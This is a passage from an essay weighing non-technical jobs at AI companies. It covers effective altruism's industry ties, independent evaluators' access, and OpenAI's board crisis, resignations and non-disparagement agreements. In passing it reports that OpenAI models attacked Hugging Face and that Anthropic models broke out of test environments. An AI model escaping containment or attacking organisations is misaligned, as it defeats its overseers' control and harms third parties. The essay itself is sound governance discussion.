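Many people considering these jobs get their advice from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and that gave rise to 80,000 Hours. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

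The charity itself discloses that Karnofsky has close ties to both its largest funder and Anthropic, which supports the first part of this criticism. Anthropic's stock market listing could strengthen such ties because, according to Shultz, many of its newly rich employees are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. If they donate heavily to AI safety groups, the income of some of Anthropic's critics could come to depend on its share price.

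The blogger Scott Alexander offers a partial reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He points out that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the industry didn't invent the concern. But Williams's complaint is closer to the worry that sincerely concerned people can still be too easy on employers who are also their friends and funders.

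Despite its ties, 80,000 Hours has become more critical of these jobs since 2020, and it now encourages people to put pressure on AI companies. The ties could still have made the charity slower to criticise the jobs, or milder in its criticism, than an independent adviser would have been. Its warnings deserve more weight than its encouragement to take the jobs, because its ties would tend to discourage such warnings.

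### Work outside the companies

Someone who accepts these objections can still work on AI risk elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggests government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and non-profits that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research. It says there are many more of these opportunities than there used to be, and that they often build career capital too. Government bodies can't match the companies' pay, which makes recruiting harder. A capable operations manager may therefore make more difference there than at Anthropic, where the next candidate is likely to be nearly as good.

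Outsiders have traditionally had much less information than employees, but this gap narrowed in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. In *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded".

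These arrangements weaken the argument that people must join a company to find out what it is doing. They also create non-technical work outside the companies, such as negotiating terms of access and explaining the findings to governments and the press. But the companies still set the terms, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR. Most people in policy or operations jobs at an evaluator would support the few colleagues who have access, and wouldn't see inside the companies.

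## What the departures from OpenAI and later resignations show

Someone who joins an AI company partly to improve it needs to know whether employees can change what the company does, especially employees who don't build the models. More public evidence on this comes from OpenAI than from any other AI company. Since 2023 its staff have helped overturn a decision by its board, resigned over safety and criticised the company in public, with very different results.

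### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Helen Toner, a board member who works on AI policy, later gave examples, which *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* summarises. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman several times gave it false information about the company's formal safety processes.

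Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The board gave way within five days, under pressure from investors as well as staff, as the website AI Productivity notes. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a law firm's review had traced Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety.

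The dispute came up again in May 2026, when witnesses testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk plans to appeal.

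The revolt is the clearest case of staff getting what they wanted, and non-technical staff took part in it. But the whole workforce could credibly threaten to leave at once, a rich employer was ready to hire them, and investors wanted the same outcome. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. A few policy staff asking to delay a release would have none of these advantages. The revolt also weakened the board, the one body that could overrule management for the sake of the mission, which probably made it harder for worried employees to get the board's help afterwards.

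### The promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days OpenAI had dissolved the team and merged its work into other research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024).

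Raemon, who wrote the forum post about the job board, says the team received nothing close to the promised amount. Raemon adds that the promise was smaller than it sounded, since 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 would be a small share of what it would have a few years later. US senators then asked the company what percentage of its computing power it was actually giving to safety research, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. Altman replied publicly in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts across the company. That differs from a promise about a single research problem, because a company can count a lot of ordinary product work as safety.

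The resignations didn't restore the team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that the number of staff working on long-term AGI risks had fallen from about 30 to 16. Sutskever and Leike were researchers, but their failure to secure a budget is relevant to non-technical staff, who need budgets too. A co-founder couldn't get the company to honour a public, numerical promise, so a policy manager with a private assurance should expect to do worse.

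### The non-disparagement agreements

Employees who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the terms in May 2024. In a passage quoted by Willison, Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed violated it.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign, with about $2 million in equity at stake, according to Time. He had joined in 2022 hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and he left because he had stopped believing it would.

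Altman replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the clause (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Documents that emerged days later made it harder to believe that the leadership as a whole hadn't known. Gizmodo reported that some departing employees had only a week to sign or give up their equity, and that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had reportedly signed the agreement. A spokesperson said the company had never taken away vested equity and never would. About a week after Piper's first report, OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

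In this case a governance researcher helped change company policy, although it also took a journalist with documents and a public outcry. The change required little sacrifice from OpenAI. It lost some control over what former staff say, whereas honouring its promise to the superalignment team would have taken scarce chips away from its products. Public pressure probably works best when a company would be embarrassed to defend a practice and would lose little by ending it.

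### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for broader protection. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks aren't yet regulated. They asked companies to

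- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the most radical, but the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

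All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. This suggests that people inside OpenAI still expected to face consequences for speaking up, even though the company had just withdrawn its agreements.

California later made part of the second request law. Its 2025 AI safety act, SB 53, requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally, and protects those staff from retaliation. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well include someone who writes safety policy but probably not a salesperson or press officer.

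### What policy and economics staff tried

Miles Brundage gives the fullest account of non-technical influence at OpenAI. He worked there for over six years, leading policy research and then advising executives and the board on "AGI readiness", or how prepared the company and the world were for increasingly capable AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangers, and with driving its first several system cards, which are public reports on a model's risks and safeguards. He is describing his own teams' work, but policy staff did help make these lasting changes to how OpenAI releases models.

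He is clearest about the obstacles to publishing. OpenAI had become so prominent, and its staff reviewed papers from so many angles, that he couldn't publish on all the topics he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and he expected policymakers to take urgent warnings more seriously from someone outside the industry.

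By the time he left in October 2024, Brundage had told OpenAI's executives and board what he thought the company needed to do. He doesn't say how much of his advice they took. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Evidently, an adviser can convince executives that the company isn't ready and still not get them to slow down.

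OpenAI split up Miles Brundage's team when he left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him on policy research, resigned soon afterwards and told colleagues she couldn't see a place to continue that work inside the company. She later testified in Musk's lawsuit, and Piedmont Exedra lists her among three witnesses who suggested that OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare.

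Brundage still advised many people to work at OpenAI. He argued that every role affects the company's culture, which matters because regulation leaves so many decisions to people inside the company. This is far more encouraging than the advice 80,000 Hours had published two months earlier, and Brundage knew the company well. But Altman commented on a draft of the essay, and OpenAI had offered to fund Brundage's next project, although he hadn't decided whether to accept. His advice to work there is therefore weaker evidence than his account of why he left.

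The economic research group, previously part of Brundage's team, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist. Tom Cunningham, a member of the group, left in September 2025. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that his parting message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED relied on unnamed sources for the message, and Cunningham declined to comment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. Briefly's article of the same title notes that the company also said it had broadened its economic research. Both Brundage and Cunningham found it difficult to publish, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to inform the public from inside a company.

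Other employees kept pressing OpenAI after they left. The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger quit in May 2024, saying she shared Leike's concerns and had others. In spring 2025 Krueger, Kokotajlo and other former employees signed an open letter opposing the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and several of them also joined a court brief, as Fortune reported. That May, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the non-profit would keep control of the restructured company. The signatories had wanted this, but officials were already scrutinising the plan and Musk was suing over it, so it is hard to say how much difference the former staff made.

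Joshua Achiam criticised OpenAI while he still worked there. In October 2025 the general counsel of Encode, a three-person policy non-profit, accused the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53. Achiam, then head of mission alignment, responded with a public thread that he said was "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI dissolved his team the following February and made him chief futurist, and in July 2026 he announced that he was leaving, without giving one specific reason (AInauten, *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company*, 2026). These events don't prove that the company punished him, but Brundage had handed some of his own projects to Achiam's team, so those projects lost the team responsible for them twice in sixteen months.

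### Should a job board list OpenAI?

In July 2024, Raemon called for 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI's vacancies, partly because of the broken promise on computing power and the secret agreements. Raemon had also heard from several former employees, some of them privately, that OpenAI's safety culture wasn't on track to handle AGI. Raemon accepted that a few people might still do good there, but they would need to work well with the leadership while keeping their own judgement, and a public job board can't select for that.

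Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise preventing catastrophe. He replied that a listing doesn't endorse the employer, because a job can be useful even at an organisation whose mission he disagrees with. Since the news about the agreements, he had limited the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, which would exclude most non-technical jobs.

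Several commenters doubted that readers would see listings so neutrally. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested separating employers the charity supports from those that merely have some useful vacancies. Habryka thought the charity was acting as a rating agency and had to be willing to publish bad ratings. He drafted a label comparing a job at OpenAI to a job at a tobacco company taken in the hope of reducing the harm the company does. Barnes changed the wording of the disclaimers within two days but kept the listings.

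Raemon also asked how the charity would recognise a safety-washed job. The example was an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher, which listed largely general machine-learning duties. Raemon saw a 60% chance that the job was mainly about making models more capable. Barnes thought the duties looked fine given the team's stated purpose. He said he already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety work, and would stop listing a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goal became less focused on safety.

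Raemon thought this placed too much trust in OpenAI's descriptions of its jobs after the superalignment promise. Managers might also describe a job sincerely but be wrong about its value.

Barnes's test is reasonable for research teams, but it doesn't work for most non-technical jobs, because operations and policy staff often produce nothing that outsiders can read. An applicant for such a job could instead ask which decisions the previous holder changed and who can overrule the person in the role. Even accurate answers may not stay true for long. Brundage's team had a clear purpose in July 2024, and OpenAI broke it up three months later.

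### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

The most widely seen resignation was Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic. He announced on X that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates the post to Tuesday 8 September.

The post had 159 million views within about two days (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, though he believed it was trying its best. His post had 41 million views, and he kept his job. In 2024, by contrast, the then-current OpenAI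 employees who signed the "right to warn" letter did so anonymously.

Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years with far less effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the difference mostly to timing. AI had made striking advances that year, and OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face, so many more people were ready to worry. Coxon had also arranged for the Wall Street Journal to cover his departure. Still, Lambert thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. Another Anthropic safety researcher had quit in February and drawn only minor attention.

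It is much less clear that the posts changed any decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns the next day and promised a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The bill was probably already in preparation, since he could promise it so quickly, and it hasn't become law. Anthropic announced the same day that it had hired METR to investigate cases of its models breaking out of test environments, but it can hardly have arranged that overnight. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model came almost three months later. By then, those incidents and the company's own evidence that AI was speeding up AI research had given its leaders other reasons for caution.

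Coxon was also warning about the future more than reporting misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make it do so later. Such a warning depends heavily on technical credibility, and a recruiter or press officer who said the same thing would probably attract less attention. Non-technical staff are better placed to expose other things, such as lobbying that contradicts a company's public position or, as in Kokotajlo's case, the terms of a contract.

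### Quiet successes and silent leavers

Most of these accounts come from people who left publicly. They tend to be more dissatisfied than colleagues who stay, and some can afford to give up a great deal of money. An operations manager who persuades a director to delay a release for more testing has no reason to announce it, and may not be allowed to. Outsiders know that Brundage's teams started external red teaming at OpenAI partly because he listed his achievements when he resigned. Companies whose policy staff are content could have many similar successes that outsiders don't know about.

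The record also leaves out failures. Raemon points out that an earlier wave of safety staff left OpenAI without criticizing it much in public, and guesses that most of them had signed non-disparagement agreements. We therefore can't infer much from their silence about whether they changed anything. An applicant can learn more by speaking privately to people who left the same job without a public statement, including some who moved to another team because theirs no longer existed.
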